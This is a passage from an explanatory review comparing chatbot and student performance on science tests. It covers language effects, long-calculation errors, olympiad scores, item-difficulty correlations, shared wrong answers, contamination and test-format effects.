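Language therefore lowered the scores but did not completely change which items were hard. If GPT-4o failed an item in Spanish, it was probably because of something that also made the item hard in English, such as the physics or a picture.

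The very low scores are harder to interpret. The items were screenshots, so GPT-4o may have failed to read the Punjabi script rather than to understand the language. The instructions were always in English, and the model often switched to English in its answers. Portuguese and Spanish were the only languages in which most answers were entirely in the language of the test. The "comoving" case shows how much damage one translated word can do, and the researchers couldn't check the quality of most translations.

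The study has no matched student results for each language either. Kortemeyer and colleagues averaged the published student scores for each inventory and compared that average with GPT-4o's score in every language. GPT-4o scored higher than the average student in 69% of cases. But a low GPT-4o score in Punjabi doesn't show how students would do on the Punjabi version, which may be harder for them too if the translation is poor.

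Newer results don't show how much the language of a question still matters. Irrelevant facts lowered models' scores in *BanglaMATH* and *DAGGER*, but the problems were in Bangla, so the losses may be larger than they would be for the same models in English. The 2024 models took the Israeli chemistry exam in Hebrew, which may also have contributed to their poor results.

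## Are long calculations still a weakness?

Items 14 and 15 of the chemistry test depend on small points of wording and also require calculation. The experts who explained them for Zeinfeld and colleagues thought that the calculation, as well as the wording, hurt the chatbots. One slip in a long calculation usually spoils the answer for anyone, so long calculations are a particular weakness of chatbots only if chatbots slip more often than students or are worse at noticing their slips.

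### How small errors add up

Suppose a calculation has n steps, a solver gets each one right with probability p, and nobody checks anything. The chance that the whole calculation is right is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, a solver gets through ten steps without an error only 60% of the time. The same formula gives the length at which the chance of success falls to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps:

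| Right per step | Chance of ten right steps | Step at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

If a chatbot's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it can manage a calculation ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short questions therefore understate progress, since they show only the small gain on a single step.

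The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the solver never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total without writing out any work. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half the runs.

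Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so a formula with constant p would have overestimated accuracy over the whole task. One cause was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, even very large models made more new errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another error is likely after a record full of them.

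Accuracy depends on the kind of step as well as the number of steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports a test of sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple rules about random symbols (if A then B, if B then C, and so on). Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, one small reasoning model fell to 70%, while all five models without reasoning training still made no mistakes.

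### Written work, checks and calculators

Models can handle much longer calculations when they write out the steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the sum of several numbers without any written work, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to about 99.8%. Seeing earlier mistakes also no longer reduced the accuracy of the reasoning models that the researchers tested for this effect. Sums are easier than many other calculations, though, because the numbers can be added in any order, whereas many calculations need the result of each step before the next.

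Checking also helps, by catching an error before the next step uses it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that samples several answers to each step and accepts one when it leads the others by a set number of votes. If there are only two possible answers and the model is right 95% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead raises the accuracy of a step to 99.985%, and the chance of getting ten steps right from 60% to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs a lead only a few votes larger.

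Voting works only if the errors vary from run to run. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing of the drone in all thirty runs, so voting would not have corrected the error.

Telling a model to check its own work is less effective. Sinha and colleagues found that it only partly stopped errors from leading to more errors. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction did not consistently improve the performance of models without a reasoning mode.

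A calculator or a tool for running code can reduce calculation errors, but it can't check whether a model has chosen the right equation. In mid-2025, *SciDA* (2025) attributed at least two thirds of models' errors in every subject except biology to calculation, including confused units and rounding. Tools reduced numerical errors in every model in the MatSciBench comparison. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code tool made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors but more unjustified assumptions and errors of logic, and a smaller share of their solutions were completely error-free. GPT-5 judged the errors in that study, so the exact rates are uncertain.

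### The two gas questions

To solve Item 14, you convert the volume of a gas to moles, use the ratio in the chemical equation to find the moles of another substance, and convert those moles to a mass. Here is a similar question with invented numbers. Propane burns according to the equation C₃H₈ + 5 O₂ → 3 CO₂ + 4 H₂O. If 1 mole of gas takes up 25 liters, what mass of water does burning 10 liters of propane produce?

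1. The propane amounts to 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 moles.
2. Each mole of propane gives 4 moles of water, so there are 1.6 moles of water.
3. A mole of water weighs 18 grams, so the answer is 28.8 grams.

A solver might mistakenly use 22.4 liters in the first step, the textbook volume of one mole of gas at 0 °C. That gives 0.446 moles of propane and, with no further mistakes, 32.1 grams of water. Checking only the last two steps would not reveal the error.

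On the real item 14, 83% of students and 46% of chatbot runs were right. On item 15, the figures were 78% and 37%. If the chatbots failed item 14 because of independent slips in three steps, they got each step right only about 77% of the time, which seems very low for steps this simple.

Item 16 is the main problem for this explanation, because it also has several steps that depend on earlier ones, yet the chatbots scored 92% on it and the students 43%. Unlike item 16, the gas questions leave conditions unstated, but they also require a different kind of calculation, so the results can't show whether the wording or the calculation caused the failures.

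Items 14 and 15 may not be independent evidence. The experts say that errors from "the previous calculation" can carry over into item 15. If they mean item 14, a chatbot that failed item 14 would usually fail item 15 too, and the two results would largely count one failure twice. The experts add that students often notice and correct inconsistencies in their own work, but a list of final answers can't show whether they do.

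The newer chatbots may already have been able to do item 14, one of the items on which the gap changed with ability. Researchers could test whether the calculation is the problem by asking the three steps as separate questions.

Other chemistry results suggest a weakness but don't establish its cause. The three 2024 models that Yacobson and colleagues tested on the Hebrew exam scored lower on questions that required multi-step reasoning. Baranwal and Vyas report that models often fail problems with more than three consecutive steps, even when they can do each step alone, and that they make arithmetic errors after setting up a problem correctly.

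Problems with more steps also tend to be harder in other ways. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of facts. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps of reasoning and 53.1% when it wrote eight. The researchers call this an association because longer reasoning is also a sign of a harder case.

### Thirteen olympiads

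Olympiad problems are a much tougher test of long calculations than the questions in the chemistry test. For ScienceArena, published in August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models on the theory papers from thirteen competitions: seven in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. The models came out between December 2025 and May 2026. In physics and chemistry, the graders followed the official marking schemes, which give points for intermediate steps, so a score reflects how far a model got through each problem.

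Official rankings from three of the competitions show how the scores compare with those of the contestants:

| | Physics 2025 (of 30) | Chemistry 2025 (of 60) | Biology 2023 (of 453) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 29.2 | 57.1 | 395.4 |
| Gold medal | 23.4 | 36.6 | 354.7 |
| Silver medal | 17.0 | 28.7 | 293.1 |
| Bronze medal | 11.5 | 26.3 | 249.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 48.95 | 431 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 44.49 | 407 |
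| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 35.77 | 415 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 19.64 | 26.06 | 337 |

Six of the fourteen models scored high enough for gold in physics, and eight did in chemistry. Seven beat the best human in biology, but none came close to the best human in chemistry. MiniMax M2.7, which had the lowest average across the thirteen competitions, would still have won silver in physics and biology.

The models' training data may include the 2025 papers. It is less likely to include the 2026 physics paper, which contestants sat in July, after all fourteen models had come out. Six models scored 29.75 out of 30 on that paper. But results varied a great deal between competitions. GLM-5.1, one of those six, scored only 8.2 out of 30 at the 2025 European physics olympiad.

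An AI model graded most of the answers. On answers from five older models, two Gemini graders came within one point of the olympiad medalists' total on every physics and chemistry paper. A Gemini grader might favor Gemini models, which took the top three places overall. But they also led in biology, where answers were marked against a key, so favoritism can't be the whole reason for their lead.

### One part at a time

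Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models score differently when they answer the parts of a problem in order instead of writing one solution to the whole problem. Four models tried both methods, and could see their earlier answers when working part by part. Working part by part gave a higher score in all 16 comparisons (four models on four exams), with an average gain of about 9% of the full marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 242 to 302 points out of 320 on the Chinese physics olympiad, while GPT-5.5 gained less than half a point on the international chemistry paper.

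A likely reason for the gain is that the models reasoned about each part separately. They got no corrections between parts, so corrections can't explain the gain. Some of what looks like an inability to do long problems therefore comes from asking for everything in one answer.

Individual scores warrant some caution because GPT-5.5 got different results on the 2025 physics paper with the same part-by-part method. It scored 25.63 points in this comparison, enough for gold, but 22.08 in the main results, enough for silver.

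### Where the marks go

The medalists' comments on the five older models show that arithmetic was rarely the main problem. In physics, the models typically made a wrong assumption early on and carried it through later parts. GPT-5 lost all the marks on two linked parts about a mechanical system because it missed that the total force had to stay constant. Its equations were detailed and consistent with each other, but they described a different situation from the one in the problem. Answering part by part doesn't fix this, because the wrong assumption stays in the conversation.

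In chemistry, models mostly lost marks on exact structures. One question involved a series of compounds built on a three-ring framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a two-ring framework instead and got no marks for three of the compounds, although some of its reaction steps made sense. The fourteen newer models also did far worse on the spatial arrangement of atoms than in physical chemistry, the branch with most of the calculation. If long calculations were the main obstacle, one would expect physical chemistry to have the lower scores.

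Biology questions often ask for several judgments about the same figure. One question shows how removing different nutrients affects algae that live in corals, then gives five statements to mark true or false. Six leading models averaged 2.83 correct out of 5, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. They often noticed the change in growth but misread which nutrients altered the algae's stage of development. Small errors add up across these judgments much as they do in a long calculation, even though the judgments don't build on one another. Someone who is right about each statement 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time.

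### A perfect paper from imperfect drafts

Huang's system, which is built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, got full marks from a human grader on the 2025 physics theory paper, even though the model's first drafts were less reliable.

In one part, the model must find the force on a mass that has moved away from its starting point. The force pushes the mass further away, but in 5 of 20 drafts the model added a minus sign, which would make the force pull the mass back, as a spring does. The next part begins by copying this result, and in 5 of 20 drafts the model added the minus sign while copying from a correct version. At those rates, a single draft of each part would get both right only about 56% of the time. Huang suspects that the model added the minus sign because it had seen so many spring problems in training.

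For this problem the system wrote four drafts of each part, merged them in pairs and then merged the two results. Whenever two drafts disagreed about the sign, the model chose the right one. If each draft has an independent 25% chance of error, all four are wrong only 0.4% of the time. Huang argues that it is easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to judge a single solution on its own. That would explain why asking a model to check its own answer helps little.

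Calculation was not the difficulty. Huang turned off the code tool for this problem because Gemini 3.1 Pro could do the numerical work reliably without it. The model also found an algebra mistake in the official solution to another problem. Contamination may have contributed to the perfect score, but it doesn't easily explain the drafts with the wrong sign.

### SUPERChem and the MMLU audit

The SUPERChem benchmark has 500 questions that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-5 and the 174 Peking University chemistry undergraduates who set the human baseline both scored around 40%. Experts marked checkpoints in the solution to each question so that the researchers could find where a model's reasoning first failed. The models had most trouble predicting the structure of a product, explaining how a reaction proceeds and relating a molecule's structure to its activity. Like the olympiad results,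 this suggests that the chemistry in a step matters more than the number of steps.

The best models have very probably overtaken the students since that tie. The highest score on a later leaderboard, Mercor's *SUPERChem*, is 74.7%, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because this leaderboard grades the reasoning as well as the final answer.

A large audit from September 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's procedural depth with a program that finds words for logical and mathematical operations and measures the longest chain of them. They conclude that, on the science and mathematics questions, more capable models lose more accuracy than weaker ones as depth increases.

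The effect is real in the data but very small. At first it looked large, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to depth. But weak models guess a lot, and guessing among four options gives about 25%, so their scores have little room to drop on deeper questions. Simulated answers with no true effect produced an even stronger correlation, −0.90.

Paquin and Jain then included guessing in their statistical model. One standard deviation of extra depth lowered the log-odds of knowing the answer by 0.300 for a chatbot of average ability, and by a further 0.086 for one whose ability was one unit (about one standard deviation) higher. If both chatbots had an 85% chance of answering a question correctly, that much extra depth would lower the average chatbot's chance to about 81% and the more able one's to about 80%.

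Even this small difference is little evidence about long calculations. The program measures the text of a question, and a short question, such as the one about burning propane, can require several steps that the text doesn't mention. Together, the nine text features that Paquin and Jain measured predicted only about 7% of the variation in difficulty among the science and mathematics questions. The models included some very small and old ones but no closed models from the leading companies, and no students took part.

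### How long is too long now?

Newer models rarely fail short procedures if they have room to reason. Kelly and colleagues counted a group of questions as solved only if a model gave 16 right answers out of 16. By that standard, Gemini 4 Carbon solved 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and step-by-step procedures at high reasoning effort, but only 55.1% at low effort. Even the lower figure is compatible with high accuracy on individual answers, since a model that gets each one right 96% of the time would get all 16 right about as often. Of the 132 errors in simple text procedures, 111 came from the smallest models in the study. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but then gave a different final answer.

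The leading models of late 2025 could still fail on problems that required extremely long reasoning. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics and other fields that each take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, although every step is manageable on its own. The longest solutions would fill a book, which no school exam requires. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

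Chatbots are still weak at long calculations when the model is small, when it answers without writing out its work, or when the calculation has far more steps than an exam question. Leading models are no longer weak at ordinary school calculations when they work through the steps, though the item-by-item comparisons with students on such calculations still rely wholly or partly on 2024 models. On longer problems, these models are more likely to lose marks by choosing the wrong sign, assumption or structure early and then working correctly from it.

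## Do chatbots make the same mistakes as students?

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly added a minus sign to an olympiad solution, perhaps because most problems about springs have one. A student could easily make the same mistake, but one example doesn't show that chatbots generally err as students do. Some researchers have checked whether the same questions are hard for both chatbots and students. Others have looked only at wrong answers, checking whether chatbots pick the wrong options that attract students. Chatbots could resemble students in one of these respects and not in the other.

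### Are the same items hard for both?

The most careful recent comparison of item difficulty uses exams for graduates rather than school science. Graduates in Spain compete for specialist training posts by taking national multiple-choice exams in medicine, nursing, psychology or pharmacy. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave 839 items from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings and to three Claude 4.5 models. Each answered the items once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, making 12 configurations. The best, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, got 94.8% right.

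On the 828 items with complete data, the candidates averaged 62.5% and the models 93.2%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ranked the items twice, by the share of candidates who answered correctly and by the share of configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

That figure is hard to judge on its own because the models were close to full marks. All 12 configurations got the same 668 items right, so those items tie for easiest, and a ranking with so many ties can't closely match the candidates' ranking. The researchers therefore simulated models that were better than people by the same amount on every item but otherwise no different.

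If the advantage is 3 units of log-odds, each simulated model has an 83% chance of getting an item right when 20% of candidates do, and a 95% chance when 50% do. The chance is about 99% for items that 80% or 90% of candidates get right. All 12 models would usually get both of these easy items right, so their answers couldn't show which is easier.

The researchers chose the size of the advantage to match the real models' average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and it fell as low as 0.40 in none of the runs. The models' high scores therefore explain only part of the mismatch in difficulty.

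The clearest difference is in items that people find hard. Every configuration correctly answered 147 items that fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with about 51 predicted by the simulation. Some of these items may be hard for people because they test obscure facts. An AI judge classed 59% of a sample of GPT-5.2's correct explanations as mainly factual recall, but no clinician checked its labels. Similar questions may also have been in the models' training data.

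Excellent human candidates might not reach the 0.63. They have gaps in particular topics too, so their results might fit the average candidate's ranking less well than the simulation assumes. García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't check this because they had only the totals for each answer option, not individual answer sheets.

No item on the Spanish exams was easy for people (at least 80% correct) and hard for the models (under 50%), though the chemistry test and the relativity inventory both had such items. But the simulation also produces none, because models this strong fail very few items of any kind, so little can be concluded from their absence. Only 48 of the 828 items had an image, so there were also few chances to see the kind of failure found in the relativity inventory.

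Evidence from science and mathematics questions is less direct because it mostly relies on difficulty ratings rather than students' results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only weak positive correlations between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, most correlations were around zero or negative. In competition mathematics, however, *RIDE* (2025) found that models tended to be less accurate on problems rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.52 between rated difficulty and accuracy.

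The correlation on the chemistry test was near zero (about −0.07), but with only 22 items, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to almost 0.4. We therefore can't tell from this test whether chemistry really differs much from the Spanish exams.

The order of difficulty matters because people often use hard questions to judge what someone can do. Under the Rasch model, a student with an even chance of answering a hard item correctly has a 95% chance on an item that is 3 units easier. On the relativity inventory, 21% of students got item 15 right and 84% got item 4 right, which puts the two items roughly 3 units apart. Gemini 3 Pro got item 15 right in every run but item 4 right in only 40% of runs. Anyone who had judged it by item 15 would have badly overestimated how well it would do on item 4.

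### The order of whole subjects

Averages over whole subjects can make a model look more like students than it is. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's scores on the 2022 edition of ENEM, the exam that millions of Brazilians take each year to enter university. GPT-4 got 93% in humanities, 84% in languages, 71% in natural sciences and 23% in mathematics. Brazilian students also do worse in natural sciences and mathematics than in the other two subjects.

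GPT-4 and students probably make mistakes for different reasons. The researchers limited GPT-4 to a single token per answer, so it couldn't write out a calculation, and its mathematics score was close to the 20% expected from guessing. This result is now out of date.

### Can chatbots predict what students find hard?

A chatbot could still correctly predict that students will struggle with an item it answers easily. This would help teachers who use chatbots to write questions at a certain level, and it would save testing agencies the cost of trying out new items on students.

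So far, chatbots aren't very good at estimating how hard test questions are for students. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 ENEM items from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with official difficulty values based on students' answers. Even with the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.37. Giving every item the average rating would have produced smaller errors than any of the models did, though it wouldn't show which items are harder.

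The models mostly underestimated how hard the items were. Of the 11,368 ratings that were furthest off, 92% were too low, and most of the large underestimates were in mathematics and natural sciences. Brazilian students find mathematics items with visual material easier than those without, but the models rated the two kinds about equally hard. The researchers had turned the pictures into text and translated the items into English, which may have hidden some of what makes an item easy or hard.

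Newer models aren't reliably better at predicting how hard students will find a question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models test items with the correct answers and asked them to estimate each item's difficulty for students. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with real difficulty. The correlation was higher for mathematics items from the SAT, a US college admission test (0.41), than for items from the US medical licensing exam (0.13). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

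The models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Li and colleagues also estimated each item's difficulty from the models' own right and wrong answers, and these estimates matched the students' results even less well than the ratings did. The ratings therefore seem to contain some information about what students find hard that the models' answers don't.

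*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a college admission test of reading and writing. GPT-4.1 labeled items as easy, medium or hard more accurately than GPT-5.4, which tended to label hard items as easier than they were. A small text model trained on about 1,000 labeled items did better than either. The two studies aren't independent, since they share three researchers and probably many questions.

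More detailed instructions can bring a chatbot's order of question difficulty much closer to that of real students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-item test on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school students had taken. When Gemini 3.0 Flash was asked to answer as a typical student would, the resulting order of difficulty correlated with the real one at only 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the prompts instead described many particular students, one at a time, such as one who can subtract simple fractions but can't borrow from a whole number.

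This was the best result among eight model setups, and it covered only one narrow skill that experts had already divided into five parts. It still suggests that a chatbot can imitate specific gaps in knowledge, even though it doesn't do so when asked to imitate a typical student.

### Which wrong answers do chatbots pick?

*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a collection of school mathematics data, gives the example of ½ + ⅓, for which one wrong answer choice is ⅖. Students get ⅖ by adding the numerators and the denominators separately. If chatbots that miss this question also choose ⅖, they may share the misconception, or at least have learned it from text.

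To test whether chatbots make the same mistakes as students, researchers need to set the right answers aside. On ENEM, Locatelli and colleagues measured how often a model's answers would agree with each student's. The student's own accuracy explained about 89% of the variation in agreement with GPT-3.5. Models that are usually right agree most with students who are usually right, so overall agreement is almost no evidence of shared mistakes. GPT-3.5's answers also looked more human than GPT-4's, partly because GPT-3.5 was less confident and spread its probability over more options, as a class of students spreads its answers.

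Tufino and colleagues published the most popular wrong option on each item of the relativity inventory. These are six of the items, with the percentage of all answers that went to that option:

| Item | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B (9%) | C (7%) | C (40%) | C (100%) |
| 10 | A (12%) | A (7%) | A (23%) | A (17%) |
| 15 | A (30%) | no errors | no errors | E (93%) |
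| 16 | C (24%) | D (27%) | D (43%) | A (70%) |
| 20 | A (42%) | B (3%) | B (87%) | B (47%) |
| 21 | A (10%) | no errors | no errors | D (57%) |

Across the whole inventory, models made errors on an item in 20 cases, counting each model and item separately. The model's most common wrong answer matched the students' in 7 of them, about what random guessing among the three wrong options would produce. In nine cases, a model gave the same wrong answer in at least 40% of its runs, and that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer.

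The most striking mismatch is on item 20, where nearly all the students who got it wrong chose A, while all three models preferred B, which at most about 5% of the students chose. The mismatch on item 4 means less, because few students got it wrong and only 9% of all students chose the most common wrong answer.

Tufino and colleagues also conclude that a model's errors concentrate on one option while students' errors are more spread out. They tested this by calculating entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are distributed. It is 0 if every answer is the same and 2 bits if the answers divide equally among four options. GPT-5.2's 60–40 split on the pendulum item gives 0.97 bits. Over the 21 items, all three models' answers had significantly lower entropy than the students' answers.

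The test confirms that the models' answers are more concentrated than the students', but it includes right answers as well as wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash got 17 items right in every run, so its entropy on those items is zero, but this doesn't show that its errors are concentrated. Answers from repeated runs of one system would also vary less than answers from 267 different people.

### Studies that found more similarity

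Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a much larger set of questions. They collected 3,202 four-option questions with real students' answers, about three quarters of them in mathematics, biology and physics. They tested open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

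When the models answered by choosing a letter and got the question wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This fell to 39% to 44% when the researchers showed no list of options and calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer. The probabilities that the models gave to the wrong letters also correlated moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37 for the larger models.

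Random choice among the wrong options is a low standard, though. Suppose that of every 100 students who miss an item, 60 choose B, 30 choose C and 10 choose D. When a model misses the item, it would choose B 33% of the time if it picked at random among the wrong options, and 60% of the time if it erred like a randomly chosen student. A rate of 55% would be well above chance but slightly less typical than a real student's. Liu and colleagues didn't calculate the rate expected from a randomly chosen student, so it isn't clear how student-like their models' errors were.

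On the Spanish exams, the models made 672 errors and chose the wrong answer most popular with candidates in 63.7% of them. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated that randomly chosen candidates who missed the same questions would have picked that answer 64.9% of the time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers call the 64.9% a plausibility baseline and conclude that the result shows neither shared misconceptions nor a systematic difference. Their caution about misconceptions is reasonable, because an option can attract both people and models just by being nearly right. But the baseline comes from people's own wrong answers, so a model that matches it is behaving much like people in this respect, and the result is not evidence that chatbots err differently.

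The published range also understates the uncertainty, because it treats all 672 errors as independent. They come from only 160 items, about four errors per item, often from closely related models.

Models also did worse on the items that mislead people most. On 147 items, the most popular answer among candidates was a wrong one. (This is a different set from the 147 hard items that every model got right, although 77 items are in both.) The models got 20.5% of their answers wrong on these misleading items, compared with 3.8% on the rest. They still avoided the popular wrong answer far more often than people did.

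### Why the results differ

For the relativity inventory, the published percentages allow a rough comparison with the other two studies. At least 191 of the models' 259 wrong answers there went to an option other than the students' favorite, so at most 26% matched it:

| Test and models | Errors that match people's favorite distractor |
|---|---|
| School and other subjects, Llama and Qwen, by letter | 49–59% |
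| The same, by answer text | 39–44% |
| Spanish health exams, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 | 64% |
| Relativity inventory, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | at most 26% |

Two of the studies appear to conflict mainly because they used different baselines. Both found that models pick the popular wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. The choice of baseline can't explain the low figure for the relativity inventory, which is below even the 33% expected from blind choice among three options.

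Newer models' mistakes don't seem to be any less like students' mistakes. GPT-5.2 was tested on both the Spanish exams and the relativity inventory, and it made most of the errors on the inventory. Its reasoning mode was on for the exams but off for the inventory, which may have affected the results. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested, larger ones matched the students' favorite wrong answer slightly more often, from 52% for the smallest Qwen model to 59% for the largest.

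*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that large models were good at predicting the correct answer but bad at predicting which wrong options would distract people. Among the subjects tested, the models' probabilities for correct answers were most human-like in reading comprehension.

The most likely explanation is the kind of item. On the relativity inventory, 155 of the 191 mismatched answers came from four items with drawings that the models misread (4, 15, 16 and 20). A chatbot that misreads the direction a drone is flying will choose the option that fits its misreading, but a student who reads the drawing correctly has no reason to choose that option. Most items on the Spanish exams are text, so models and people at least start from the same information.

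Misread drawings don't explain all the differences between chatbots' errors and students' errors. On item 21, GPT-5.2 read the picture correctly but still chose D in 57% of runs, an option that students rarely pick. Its errors on item 6 weren't visual either, but there it chose the wrong answer that students pick most often. A few items like these can't show whether chatbots' errors in physics reasoning generally resemble students' errors. A better test would give current models several hundred text-only science items for which students' choices are known, and compare the models' errors with those of randomly chosen students who missed the same items.

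## How much of the pattern comes from the way the chatbots were tested?

Testing choices, such as whether to turn on a model's reasoning mode, affect every comparison with students, and most of them predictably raise or lower scores. Contamination raises scores, so it could explain why chatbots lead on some questions but not why they fail others. An awkward answer format, a missing reasoning mode or an old model lowers scores, so any of these could explain the failures.

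### Had the models seen the questions?

Most concept inventories have been public for years, often with their answer keys. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer chatbots may have scored very high in chemistry because they saw the questions during training. If so, what looks like an advantage in chemistry in their DIF analysis could be memorization.

The relativity inventory largely avoids this problem because it was unpublished when Tufino and colleagues gave it to the chatbots. All three models still answered 11 of the 21 items correctly in nearly every run, including item 11, which 70% of the students got wrong. The chatbots' lead on such items can't come from memorized answers. The drone question is on the same test, so the uneven profile doesn't depend on contamination either.

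An unpublished test can't show how models would handle unfamiliar physics. The relativity items are new, but they use standard textbook ideas, and the models have probably seen many similar problems about boats and falling boxes. The protection is also temporary, because Tufino and colleagues printed item 4 in full, along with the answer key to all 21 items. A correct answer to item 4 from a future model will therefore be weaker evidence that it can read the drawing.

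For public olympiad papers, Zhao and colleagues use a weaker safeguard, comparing each model's release date with the month when the exam became public. They don't treat an earlier release as proof that a model hadn't seen the material, partly because they couldn't confirm which version of each model they had reached. They count the dates as a real safeguard only for Gemini 2.5 Pro's gold-level scores on the 2025 chemistry and physics papers, which contestants sat three to five weeks after the model's release.

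Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score on the same physics paper is more doubtful, since the model came out seven months after the exam. But the model did slightly better on the 2026 paper, which contestants sat after its release. If memory had been the main reason for the 2025 score, the score on the newer paper would probably have been lower.

Two checks on other tests also found little sign of contamination. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, accuracy didn't differ between exam years after adjusting for the model, language, subject area and figures. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave thirteen models 98 textbook problems and 102 original ones in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. The original problems weren't notably harder for the strongest models. Neither check rules out contamination, because exams from all those years may be in the training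 data, and an original problem can closely resemble a published one.

Exposure to a question also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer it correctly. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, gave GPT-5 a 1994 test on motion graphs, asking each of its 26 questions 60 times. GPT-5 averaged 84%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. But on item 14, GPT-5 was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 was right 82% of the time, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the answer options.

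### The whole test or one question at a time

Zeinfeld and colleagues gave the chatbots the whole chemistry test as a PDF and asked only for final answers, while Tufino and colleagues sent one item at a time and had the models write out their work.

The PDF method could lower scores on questions with pictures if the chat service shrinks the pages or extracts the text and loses the figures. It could also lower scores on calculations. A model without a reasoning mode that returns only a list of answers has to give the letter for item 14 right after the letter for item 13, without writing down intermediate steps such as the number of moles of gas. Any item it skips counts as wrong.

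Calvera-Rayo, Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open- and Closed-Source Large Language Models in Spanish Health Specialized Examinations*, compared the two ways of presenting a test directly. They gave five models 200-question exams in pharmacy and biology, once as single-question screenshots and once as a full document:

| Model | Pharmacy, one at a time | Pharmacy, full document | Biology, one at a time | Biology, full document |
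|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.5% | 80% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 93.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Grok 4 | 92.5% | 23% | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 59% | 87% | 97.5% |

The effect depends heavily on the model. Half of the ten scores changed by 3 points or less, but Grok 4 fell from 92.5% to about the level of guessing in pharmacy, probably because it failed to read the document or work through it. Qwen3 did better with the document, perhaps because it had trouble with the screenshots. The experiment changed both the number of questions and the way the model received them.

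*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports a smaller effect on a professional exam. When the questions came one at a time, GPT-4's score rose from 78% to 83% and GPT-5's from 81% to 84%. Neither gain is statistically significant alone. Across both models, only one format produced the right answer in 127 cases, and in 77 of those it was the single-question format. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same questions, but a small real effect seems likely.

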